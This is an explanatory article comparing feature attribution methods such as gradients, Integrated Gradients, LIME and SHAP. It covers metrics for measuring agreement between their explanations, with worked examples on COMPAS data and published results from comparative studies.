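# Disagreement between explainability methods: what comparative studies found and what it means for choosing an explainer

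## What feature attribution methods compute

A feature attribution method explains an output of a trained machine-learning model. It takes the model and one input and returns a list of scores, one for each input feature, each measuring how much that feature contributed to the output. The list is called a feature attribution, and any method that produces one is called an explainer. Researchers developed explainers because neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees often predict better than simpler models but have too many parameters for a person to trace how they reach a particular prediction.

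The simplest setting is tabular data, where each row describes one case and each column one feature. A standard example is data from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that scores criminal defendants in the United States for their risk of reoffending. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) used a version with 4,937 defendants and seven features: age, sex, race, number of prior crimes, length of stay in jail, degree of the charge, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years. A prediction model for such data is a function $f$ that takes the $d$ numbers in a row, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and returns a single number $f(x)$, such as the probability that the defendant belongs to the high-risk group.

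The explainers described here are applied after training (post hoc) and don't change the model's parameters. Most of them produce local explanations, which concern one prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) distinguishes these from global explanations, which summarise the importance of the features over a whole dataset. One well-known global method, the permutation test, shuffles a single column and records how much the model's error grows. A feature's local and global importance can differ. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) gives the example of a linear model with a large coefficient on one feature. That feature matters a great deal across the dataset but contributes almost nothing to the prediction for a person whose value is close to zero.

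Ideally, a local attribution splits the prediction into parts:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$ and $\phi_0$ is a starting value. Different authors call this property local accuracy, completeness or summation-to-delta. Some explainers are not designed to satisfy it, and those that satisfy it exactly start from different values of $\phi_0$.

### Gradients

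The oldest of the explainers for neural networks uses the gradient, the vector of partial derivatives of the output with respect to each feature:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient score measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in feature $i$, with the other features held fixed. Because it is a rate, it depends on the feature's units. Measuring the stay in jail in weeks instead of days makes its gradient seven times as large, although nothing about the defendant has changed.

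Gradients can also fluctuate sharply between inputs that look the same to a person. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed to average them over $n$ copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon_k$ added:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x+\epsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}$$

SmoothGrad measures the model's sensitivity to each input feature, averaged over noisy copies of the input. In the original experiments on images, judged by eye, noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the input's range looked best, and using more than 50 copies added little. Anyone comparing implementations should check whether they take the absolute value of each gradient before averaging, as some do, because this discards the sign. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that only the signed average is the gradient of a smoothed version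 of the model.

A gradient measures only how the output changes close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only feature gets a score of zero, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

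### Differences from a baseline

Saying that the feature in that example contributed 1 requires comparing $x = 2$ with a reference input, here $x = 0$. This reference input is called the baseline and written $x'$. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by pointing out that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For an image classifier, the usual baseline is a black image. Tabular data has no such obvious baseline, and analysts use a row of zeros, the average row, or a whole set of rows drawn from the training data.

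Gradient×Input multiplies each gradient by the value of the feature:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient × input estimates how much a feature adds compared with a value of zero, assuming that the slope at $x$ stays the same between $x$ and zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows that the method uses this zero baseline, which is easy to overlook because the formula has no $x'$. A feature whose value is zero therefore always scores zero. For example, a defendant's lack of prior crimes scores zero unless the analyst has first standardised the data so that zero stands for the average.

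Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, replaces the slope at $x$ with the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\,dt$$

Here $g_i$ is the partial derivative of $f$ with respect to feature $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The features' scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between this prediction and the baseline's. In practice, software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. In the flat example, the method gives the feature its full score of 1.

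The choice of baseline can change every feature's attribution. Sarpong and Commey take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature scores 0 because it equals its baseline value, and the second scores 1. Each set of scores is correct for its baseline.

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, also splits $f(x) - f(x')$ among the features, but does so layer by layer. It runs both the baseline and the actual input through the network and takes the difference in each neuron's activation. For a neuron with a single input, the simplest rule, Rescale, divides the change in the neuron's output by the change in its input. This ratio, called the multiplier, replaces the derivative used in ordinary backpropagation. Multiplying and summing the ratios backwards from the output gives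 a score for each feature in one pass. Since a ratio over a finite step can be non-zero where the derivative is zero, flat regions are less likely to hide a feature's contribution.

All of these methods except DeepLIFT need a model with useful derivatives, and DeepLIFT needs a neural network. A decision tree meets neither requirement, because it isn't a neural network and its output is a step function with a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

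### A linear model fitted nearby

LIME treats the model as a black box, using only its predictions. Its scores are the coefficients of a simple linear model that approximates $f$ near $x$. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with the example of a model that diagnoses a patient with flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, so a doctor can decide whether the reasoning is sound.

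How the neighbourhood comes about matters a good deal on tabular data, and Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the steps of the default software for continuous features:

1. Divide each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data.
2. Create artificial rows. For each feature, pick a bin at random and draw a value within it. Set $z_{ki} = 1$ if feature $i$ of artificial row $x_k$ falls in the same bin as in the original row, and 0 otherwise.
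3. Compute $f(x_k)$ for every artificial row, and weight the row by $\pi_k = \exp(-m_k / 2\nu^2)$, where $m_k$ is the number of features that have left their original bin and $\nu$ is a width that the user can set.
4. Fit a weighted linear regression to the results:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_k \pi_k\Big(f(x_k) - \beta_0 - \sum_i \beta_i z_{ki}\Big)^2 + \Omega(\beta)$$

The term $\Omega(\beta)$ penalises complicated explanations. The score of feature $i$ is $\beta_i$, the estimated effect of the feature being in its current bin rather than another. Apart from sampling noise, two defendants who share all their bins receive the same explanation, but a small change that moves a value into another bin can change the explanation completely. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is strongly curved even close to $x$, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

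### Removing features and sharing out the difference

Occlusion is the most direct test of a feature's influence: remove it and see what changes.

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

Occlusion scores a feature by removing it and measuring how much the model's output changes. Most models cannot accept a row with a missing value, so occlusion replaces the feature with a baseline value, often zero. The scores can mislead when either of two features is enough to produce the same output. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network whose output grows with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1 and then stays level. If both inputs equal 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so occlusion gives both a score of zero even though together they produced the whole output.

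Shapley values deal with this by removing features in every possible combination. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. To apply them one needs a value function $v(S)$, the rule that fixes what the model outputs when only the features in a set $S$ count as known. There are three common rules:

- **Single reference:** give the unknown features their baseline values.
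- **Marginal:** fill in the unknown features from randomly chosen rows of the data, whatever the known features are, and average the predictions.
- **Conditional:** average the predictions only over cases that match the known features, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

The marginal and conditional rules give the same scores when the features are independent, but features in real data seldom are. Suppose a model uses only $x_1$, and the dataset also contains an exact copy of it, $x_2$. Under the marginal rule, $x_2$ scores zero because changing it does not affect the model's output. Under the conditional rule, the two features share the credit equally because knowing $x_2$ amounts to knowing $x_1$. A drawback of the marginal rule is that it may evaluate the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, such as a teenager with thirty prior convictions.

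With the value function settled and $N$ standing for the set of all $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ is revealed, taken over all orders in which the features can be revealed one at a time. The fraction in the formula is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. Under the marginal and conditional rules, the scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the average prediction. In the network where occlusion failed, each input receives a score of ½ when the baseline is zero for both.

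Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized this idea under the name SHAP. They proved that, for a given value function, Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties: the scores sum to the prediction, missing features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The theorem does not determine which value function to use. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional rule but compute them by assuming that the features are independent, which in effect gives the marginal rule.

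The exact sum runs over $2^d$ sets of features. KernelSHAP, their general-purpose method, obtains the same values from a weighted linear regression much like LIME's, but without bins and with a weight for each set of

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

Very small and very large sets get the most weight. With seven features, a set of one has ten times the weight of a set of three. For COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues were able to compute exact values by evaluating all 128 sets. German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, has twenty features and over a million possible sets, so they drew 3,000 samples. TreeSHAP avoids sampling for tree ensembles by using the structure of the trees. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. Sarpong and Commey note that it has two versions. One applies the marginal rule to a reference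 dataset, and the other approximates the conditional rule from the paths that the training rows took through each tree.

Covert and colleagues found that 26 existing methods, occlusion, LIME and SHAP among them, all simulate the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they examine, and how they condense the results into one score. A linear model, $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, shows how far apart the definitions lie even where the model's workings are in plain sight:

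| Explainer | Question | Score of feature $i$ in a linear model | Models it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | How sensitive is the output? | $w_i$ | Differentiable |
| Gradient×Input | What does the feature add, compared with zero? | $w_i x_i$ | Differentiable |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | How does this input differ from a baseline? | $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ | Differentiable; neural networks for DeepLIFT |
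| LIME | What linear model fits nearby? | $w_i$ times a factor set by the bins | Any |
| Occlusion | What changes without this feature? | $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ | Any |
| KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP | How is the gap from the average prediction shared out? | $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$, marginal rule | Any for KernelSHAP; tree ensembles for TreeSHAP |

### Why people run several explainers at once

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms, and 22 of them said they almost always apply more than one explainer to the same prediction. Nobody has a list of correct attributions for a real model to check against, and running another explainer takes little effort. If several explainers pick out the same features, analysts hope the result reflects the model rather than the choice of explainer. One interviewee wanted the outputs to "give me consistent insights".

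Researchers have judged explainers by whether they agree with one another, a practice that Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, call "agreement as evaluation". They trace it to work from 2019 on attention weights, the numbers by which some language models weight the words of a text. That work treated a weak correlation with other explainers as evidence against attention as an explanation, and later authors offered a stronger correlation as evidence that they had improved it. Neely and colleagues object that this assumes there is one ideal ranking of the features and that every good explainer comes close to it. A ranking captures only a narrow part of what a model does, and several different rankings may be equally faithful to the model. Without known correct attributions, they argue, a correlation between two rankings shows only that the rankings are similar. The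 objection seems right, and it applies to agreement as much as to conflict, because two explainers built on the same algorithm will tend to agree for that reason alone. Neely and colleagues left such pairs out of their own averages.

Their workshop paper compared five explainers and attention-based explanations on two neural networks and five text datasets, and its subtitle describes explainers as "prone to disagreement". In February 2022, Krishna and colleagues introduced the name "disagreement problem" in a study of six explainers, eight models and four datasets. They use the term for both the conflict between explanations of the same prediction and the practical difficulty of deciding which explanation to rely on.

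## How to score agreement between two explanations

Two explainers almost never return the same numbers for the same prediction, so anyone comparing them has to first decide which differences matter. In half-hour interviews, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 data scientists what they count as a disagreement. All of them used local explainers such as LIME, SHAP or gradients in their daily work.

Twenty-one of the 25 interviewees (84%) called the set of top features "the most critical piece of information" they rely on, and they considered two explanations to disagree if their top features differed. They usually looked at the first five to ten. Nineteen (76%) also counted a difference in a feature's sign as disagreement. One recalled a loan denial where one explanation had a past bankruptcy counting towards the denial and another had it counting against. The interviewee would have trusted the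 model given the first explanation and distrusted it given the second. Eighteen (72%) paid close attention to the order of the top features, and sixteen (64%) checked the relative order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score.

Twenty-four of the 25 people asked thought that raw scores from different explainers are not directly comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of a prediction.

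These views come from interviews with a small group recruited through explainability mailing lists at three companies. They show which differences working analysts notice, but not whether those differences help to tell a right explanation from a wrong one.

### Six measures and a worked example

Krishna and colleagues turned the answers into six measures. Let $T_A$ and $T_B$ be the sets of top-k features in explanations A and B, ranked by the size of their scores without regard to sign. Feature agreement is the share of top-k features that the two have in common:

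$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{k}$$

Three stricter measures also divide by $k$ but count a shared feature only if it meets a further condition. Rank agreement requires the feature to have the same rank in both explanations, sign agreement requires the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. None of the three can exceed feature agreement.

Suppose two explainers have scored the same high-risk prediction from a model trained on the COMPAS data. The scores here are invented:

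| Feature | Score in A | Rank in A | Score in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior crimes | +0.40 | 1 | +0.30 | 2 |
| Age | −0.30 | 2 | −0.35 | 1 |
| Reoffended | +0.20 | 3 | +0.15 | 3 |
| Jail stay | +0.10 | 4 | −0.08 | 5 |
| Charge | +0.05 | 5 | +0.03 | 6 |
| Sex | −0.04 | 6 | +0.01 | 7 |
| Race | +0.02 | 7 | −0.12 | 4 |

With $k = 5$, A and B share four top features (prior crimes, age, reoffending and jail stay), so feature agreement is 4/5, or 0.8. Jail stay has opposite signs in A and B, so sign agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. Only reoffending has the same rank in both, and its sign also matches, so rank agreement and signed rank agreement are both 1/5, or 0.2. Depending on the metric, an analyst could truthfully report that these explanations agree on 80% or 20% of their top features.

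The other two measures compare the order of a set of $n$ features that the user picks, such as salary and credit score. In their own experiments on tabular and text data, Krishna and colleagues used all the features. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient. If $r_A(i)$ and $r_B(i)$ are the ranks of feature $i$ and there are no ties, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \big(r_A(i) - r_B(i)\big)^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

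Spearman's rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. In the example, the squared rank differences add up to 14, which gives $1 - 84/336 = 0.75$. Race moves three places, which accounts for 9 of the 14.

Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Seven features form 21 pairs. A and B order four of them differently: prior crimes and age, and race paired with each of jail stay, charge and sex. They agree on the other 17, so the score is 17/21, or 0.81.

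Research on language models more often uses Kendall's tau. It is the number of pairs that the two explanations rank in the same order minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here tau is $(17-4)/21 = 0.62$. Without ties, tau equals twice the pairwise rank agreement minus 1, so reporting both adds no information.

These values can change without warning depending on how the software ranks features. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) ranks features by absolute score and gives tied features their average rank. A routine that ranks the signed scores instead would put age last in both explanations and return a Spearman correlation of 0.82 for the same example. The handling of ties matters most when an explainer gives many features a score of exactly zero.

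### What random rankings would score

With seven features and $k = 5$, a feature agreement of 0.8 is only one shared feature above the minimum, because any two sets of top features must share at least three. To calculate the scores expected by chance, suppose that B ranks the $d$ features at random. Each of A's top-k features then has a probability of $k/d$ of being among B's top k, so the expected feature agreement is $k/d$. The feature at any given rank in A has a probability of $1/d$ of holding the same rank in B, so the expected rank agreement is $1/d$ whatever the value of $k$. Any pair of features is equally likely to come out in either order, so the expected pairwise rank agreement is 0.5. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients average zero, because every order is as likely as its reverse and reversing it flips the coefficient's sign.

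| Measure | A against B | Random ranking, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, $k=5$ | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Sign agreement, $k=5$ | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Rank agreement, $k=5$ | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Signed rank agreement, $k=5$ | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.75 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.62 | 0 |

The two values for signs are based on the assumption that each sign is random, with positive and negative equally likely. In real explanations, the top features often have mostly positive scores, so their signs agree by chance more often.

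An average doesn't show how often a random ranking would match A as closely as B did. There are 21 ways to choose five features out of seven. One of them matches A's top five exactly and ten share four features with it, so a random ranking reaches a feature agreement of at least 0.8 in 11 cases out of 21. Only 167 of the 5,040 possible orders, about 3%, reach a Spearman correlation of 0.75 or more. With only seven features, feature agreement at $k = 5$ can barely distinguish the agreement between A and B from chance, but the Spearman correlation across all seven can.

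The chance level also affects comparisons between datasets. With $k = 5$, feature agreement by chance is 0.71 on the seven features of COMPAS and 0.25 on the twenty features of German Credit. Using a fixed percentage of the features instead of a fixed number removes this difference, because chance feature agreement equals $k/d$, which then stays the same. It doesn't help with rank agreement, whose chance level drops from 0.14 on COMPAS to 0.05 on German Credit. We should therefore expect lower rank agreement on German Credit even if the explainers conflict no more than on COMPAS.

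Researchers who select genes as disease markers have long faced the same problem and often use Kuncheva's index, which subtracts the overlap expected by chance. As *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) defines it, for two sets of $k$ features with $r$ in common,

$$I = \frac{r\,d - k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

The index is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. Kuncheva calls agreement high above 0.5, and A and B score only $(28-25)/10 = 0.3$. Correcting for chance makes a practical difference. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) computed a range of overlap measures for all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven features, and the only uncorrected measure differed strongly from all the others.

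However, any two explainers that respond to the model at all should agree more than random shuffles do. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a stricter reference, the Mallows model, which treats both rankings as noisy copies of one common ranking. The probability of a ranking is multiplied by $q$ for every pair of features that it orders differently from the common one. With $q = 0$ both copies are perfect, and as $q$ approaches 1 they approach random shuffles. Choosing $q$ is difficult. Hwang and colleagues use values from 0.3 to 0.5, partly because about 0.4 matched the variation in their own results, so their reference level is not independent of the data it is used to judge.

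### The number of top features and small changes in rank

The effect of $k$ shows up when the example is scored at every possible value:

| $k$ | Feature agreement | By chance | Kuncheva's index | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.14 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
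| 6 | 0.83 | 0.86 | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined | 0.14 |

From $k = 4$ upwards, feature agreement rises steadily while the corrected index falls. At $k = 6$, the feature agreement of 0.83 is slightly worse than chance. At $k = 7$, both lists contain every feature, so any two explanations have perfect feature agreement. The most useful result is at $k = 3$, where A and B name the same three features, while a random ranking would match only 43% of them on average. The score at $k = 5$ alone does not show this.

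Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, found the same dependence on real explanations. They applied six explainers to one language model, DistilBERT, on one dataset of sentence pairs. For pairs of explainers with low or medium agreement, the score went up as $k$ grew. They suggest setting $k$ separately for each explanation by counting the words whose scores are above average and higher than those of both neighbouring words. This gave an average of 4.5 words for a version of SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, while human annotators had marked about four. Agreement for Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input was higher with this rule than with small fixed values of $k$, but not higher than with fixed values above 5. The rule compares neighbouring words, so it does not carry over to tabular data like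 COMPAS, where the columns can be in any order.

Scoring methods still vary between papers. *CID* (2025) compares a new explainer with three existing ones by feature agreement at $k = 4$. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compares five explainers on their top 20 words using the Jaccard index, the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list. One reason it gives is that the index needs no further threshold once $k$ is fixed. The same is true of feature agreement, and for a given $k$ the two measures always rank pairs of explanations in the same order. For example, a feature agreement of 0.8 corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.67. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) more helpfully reports the overlap for the top 5, 10, 20 and 25% of features, so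 readers can check whether a conclusion depends on the cut-off.

Rank agreement has the opposite weakness, because one change near the top can remove most of the matches. If charge moves from fifth place to first in A and everything else stays in order, the top five features are the same, so feature agreement is 1. But the other four each drop one place, so rank agreement is 0. Spearman's correlation is 0.64 and pairwise rank agreement is 0.81, which reflect the change much better. In the original example, too, prior crimes and age swap places although their scores differ by only 0.10 in A and 0.05 in B.

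Krishna and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer a softer version, weighted rank agreement, which gives partial credit for near misses:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in T_A \cap T_B}\left(1 - \frac{|r_A(i) - r_B(i)|}{k}\right)$$

A and B score 0.68 on it, compared with 0.49 for a random ranking. Another option is rank-biased overlap, which Hwang and colleagues use. It computes the feature agreement at every depth from 1 to $d$ and averages the results, giving the first few ranks the most weight. Both measures suit a reader who cares about the top of the list but doesn't need an exact match.

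### Comparing the scores themselves

Ranks discard the distances between scores. In A, prior crimes score twice as much as reoffending, while charge and sex are practically tied, yet each of these pairs simply counts as one feature above another. One measure that keeps the distances is the Jensen-Shannon distance. The analyst drops the signs and divides each explanation's scores by their total, so that they become shares $p_i$ and $q_i$ that add up to 1. With $m_i$ as the average of the two shares, the distance is

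$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}}$$

The distance is 0 for identical shares and 1 when the two explanations give weight to entirely different features. For A and B it is 0.21, and about two thirds of the sum under the root comes from race, whose share rises from 2% to 12%. *Evaluating the Explainers* (2022), which studies models that predict students' success in online courses, computes the distance for each student and then averages the results. It also computes Spearman's correlation, and the two measures show the same pattern. Scaling the scores to shares removes the effect of their totals, which partly answers the interviewees' objection to comparing raw numbers. The distance ignores signs, so reversing every sign in B would leave it at 0.21.

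Pearson's correlation uses both the sign and the size of the scores. It measures how closely one explanation's scores follow a straight-line function of the other's, and for A and B it is 0.93. Schwarzschild and colleagues, who train neural networks so that explainers agree on them more often, show that it can differ greatly from Spearman's correlation. In one of their examples, the features have the same magnitudes in both explanations, and therefore the same ranks, so Spearman's correlation is 1, but Pearson's is −0.83 because the signs differ. In another, Pearson's correlation is 1 although the ranks differ considerably. They ended up rewarding both correlations in training.

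Euclidean distance between two lists of scores is harder to recommend. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP repeatedly on the same predictions, using five types of model and four tabular datasets. For one neural network on a credit-scoring dataset, almost no pairs of runs exceeded the reference level for Euclidean distance, but 49% exceeded the reference level for differences in the top three features. The two levels come from different random models, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap is easy to explain, because tiny changes can reorder features that have similar scores. Whether this matters depends on how the explanation is used. If a bank must give an applicant the three main reasons for a refusal, a change in the top three features would change the reasons it gives, however small the change in the scores.

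### Averages over many predictions

Studies usually compute a measure for each case in a test set and report the mean, but very different sets of scores can have the same mean. Two explainers have a mean rank correlation of 0.5 if the correlation is 0.5 for every defendant, or if it is 1 for half of the defendants and 0 for the other half. In the second case, an analyst who knew which half a defendant belonged to could rely on the agreement in one group and would have to investigate the other.

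Krishna and colleagues publish the full distributions alongside their averages, and on COMPAS most of the 15 pairs of explainers had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. Their standard errors can easily make the explainers look more consistent than they are, because a standard error measures the uncertainty of the mean and shrinks as the test set grows. For the neural network on COMPAS, the standard errors were at most 0.009, but with 1,198 defendants, a standard error of 0.009 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.3 between individual cases. Quartiles, or the share of cases below some chosen level, would be more informative.

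### Agreement and quality

The most pointed criticism of these scores comes from experiments on language models by Neely and colleagues in 2021. They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two SHAP variants on two models, a BiLSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions, and DistilBERT, a small transformer. The datasets covered two tasks, judging whether a film review is positive and judging how two sentences relate. For each dataset, the researchers drew 500 test examples, ranked all the words in each, and computed Kendall's tau between the explainers' rankings.

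Tau between the explainers averaged 0.27 across models and tasks, and tau between the explainers and the attention weights averaged 0.17. The explainers' average was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. On single sentences from film reviews, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had a tau of 0.87 when explaining the BiLSTM and 0.05 when explaining DistilBERT. Agreement between two explainers evidently depends on the model being explained, so a result from one model is a poor guide to agreement on another.

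A longer version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), examines what such low values mean for a reader. One example is a review that calls a film as interesting as an insurance commercial. The six explanations look rather alike when highlighted on the page, and nearly all of them mark "technically" as important, but their average tau is 0.01. Kendall's tau gives every pair of words the same weight, so the order of articles and punctuation marks counts as much as that of the words that matter.

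Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, accept this point but attribute the problem to the choice of coefficient. They construct a seven-word sentence in which both explanations score "great" at 0.8 or more and every other word at 0.06 or less. The two explanations rank the other six words in opposite orders, so Kendall's tau is −0.43, while Pearson's correlation is 0.99. In their experiments with four explainers, two models and four datasets, Pearson's correlation was consistently higher than tau, which they take as a sign that tau penalizes trivial differences.

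That inference is only partly sound, because tau tends to be lower than Pearson's correlation even when the data contain no trivial differences. For normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of 0.21 corresponds to a tau of about 0.13. Jukić and colleagues found nearly the same values, 0.21 and 0.12, for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on DistilBERT with one of their datasets. In some other cases, especially the long film reviews with the BiLSTM, the gap is wider than the difference in scale can explain, and the minor words probably contribute to it. But a Pearson correlation of 0.21 is still low, and Neely and colleagues report that Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients gave them similar results to tau. A single dominant feature can also determine Pearson's correlation. In the seven-word sentence, it stays near 1 however the other six words are ranked, so it doesn't help someone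 who wants to know the second and third reasons for a decision.

The argument about coefficients stems from a disagreement about what a low score implies. Jukić and colleagues hold that a trained model can have only one correct ranking of the features for a given decision, so when two explainers differ, at least one is unfaithful to the model. Neely and colleagues doubt that a single ideal ranking exists, and a linear model supports their doubt. The gradient ranks features by $w_i$ and Gradient×Input ranks them by $w_i x_i$, and these rankings can be completely different even though each is exactly right for the quantity it measures. The argument of Jukić and colleagues therefore holds only for explainers that measure the same thing. Sarpong and Commey similarly regard a disagreement as informative only if both methods share a value function, a baseline and the other settings that define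 the score.

A shared baseline can produce high agreement, just as a shared algorithm can. Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero both give a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero, such as a clean record, even though that feature may have affected the prediction. Neely and colleagues reject rank correlation as a measure of an explanation's quality, and in their 2021 paper they recommend diagnostic tests of each explainer instead. In the 2022 version they also recommend checking whether explanations fit human intuition for the task. This advice is weaker, because a model may have reached its prediction for reasons that no person would find intuitive.

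They do consider agreement scores useful for checking whether methods are interchangeable. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values and are often just called SHAP, but their average tau in the 2021 experiments was only 0.28. If both approximate the same Shapley values, at least one does so poorly.

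## What comparisons on criminal-justice data found

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, now called Equivant, scores each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. According to *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), the news organisation ProPublica raised the concern that the algorithm often rated black defendants as a higher risk than they were, and it put its data, including each defendant's COMPAS score, on GitHub.

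The COMPAS algorithm is proprietary, so researchers train their own models on ProPublica's data and explain those instead. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, the models predict whether COMPAS rated a defendant low-risk or high-risk. They use reoffending within the next two years as one of seven inputs rather than predicting it, which is an odd choice because COMPAS rates defendants before that outcome is known. Later reoffending cannot have influenced the COMPAS rating, so a high attribution score for it means only that the researchers' model uses it to infer the rating. The comparison between explainers is still fair, since they all explain the same model, but the attributions reveal little about how COMPAS works.

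### Six explainers on COMPAS

Krishna and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a gradient-boosted tree model on data from 4,937 defendants. They applied LIME and KernelSHAP to all four models. The other explainers (Gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients) need derivatives, so they ran only on the logistic regression and the neural network. This gives 15 pairs of explainers to compare for each of those two models and one pair for each tree model.

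Krishna and colleagues explained predictions for 1,482 test defendants in their 2022 preprint and for 1,198 in the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. In both, they increased the number of random samples for each explainer until adding more barely changed the scores, so too few samples can't be the main reason for the explainers' disagreement on COMPAS.

Gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, on every measure and at every value of $k$. The four pairs that mix these two groups, such as Gradient and Integrated Gradients, consistently disagreed more. The formulas for a linear model would predict this pattern.

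How serious the disagreement looks depends on the threshold. Krishna and colleagues call disagreement non-trivial if the average score is below 0.75, or below 0.50 for rank correlation. With $k = 5$ out of seven features, a random ranking already has an average feature agreement of 0.71, so a pair of explainers can score above 0.75 while doing hardly better than chance. For rank agreement, a pair scoring 0.5 falls below the threshold even though it does far better than the 0.14 expected by chance. The explainers scored somewhat higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other four measures, but those two measures also have the highest chance levels. The higher scores therefore don't show that the explainers mostly agree on which features matter and differ only on the details.

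The researchers chose 0.50 as a cut-off. Sarpong and Commey appear to treat it as a result when they say the study found median rank correlations below 0.5. No single figure could describe the results well, because some pairs agree strongly and others conflict.

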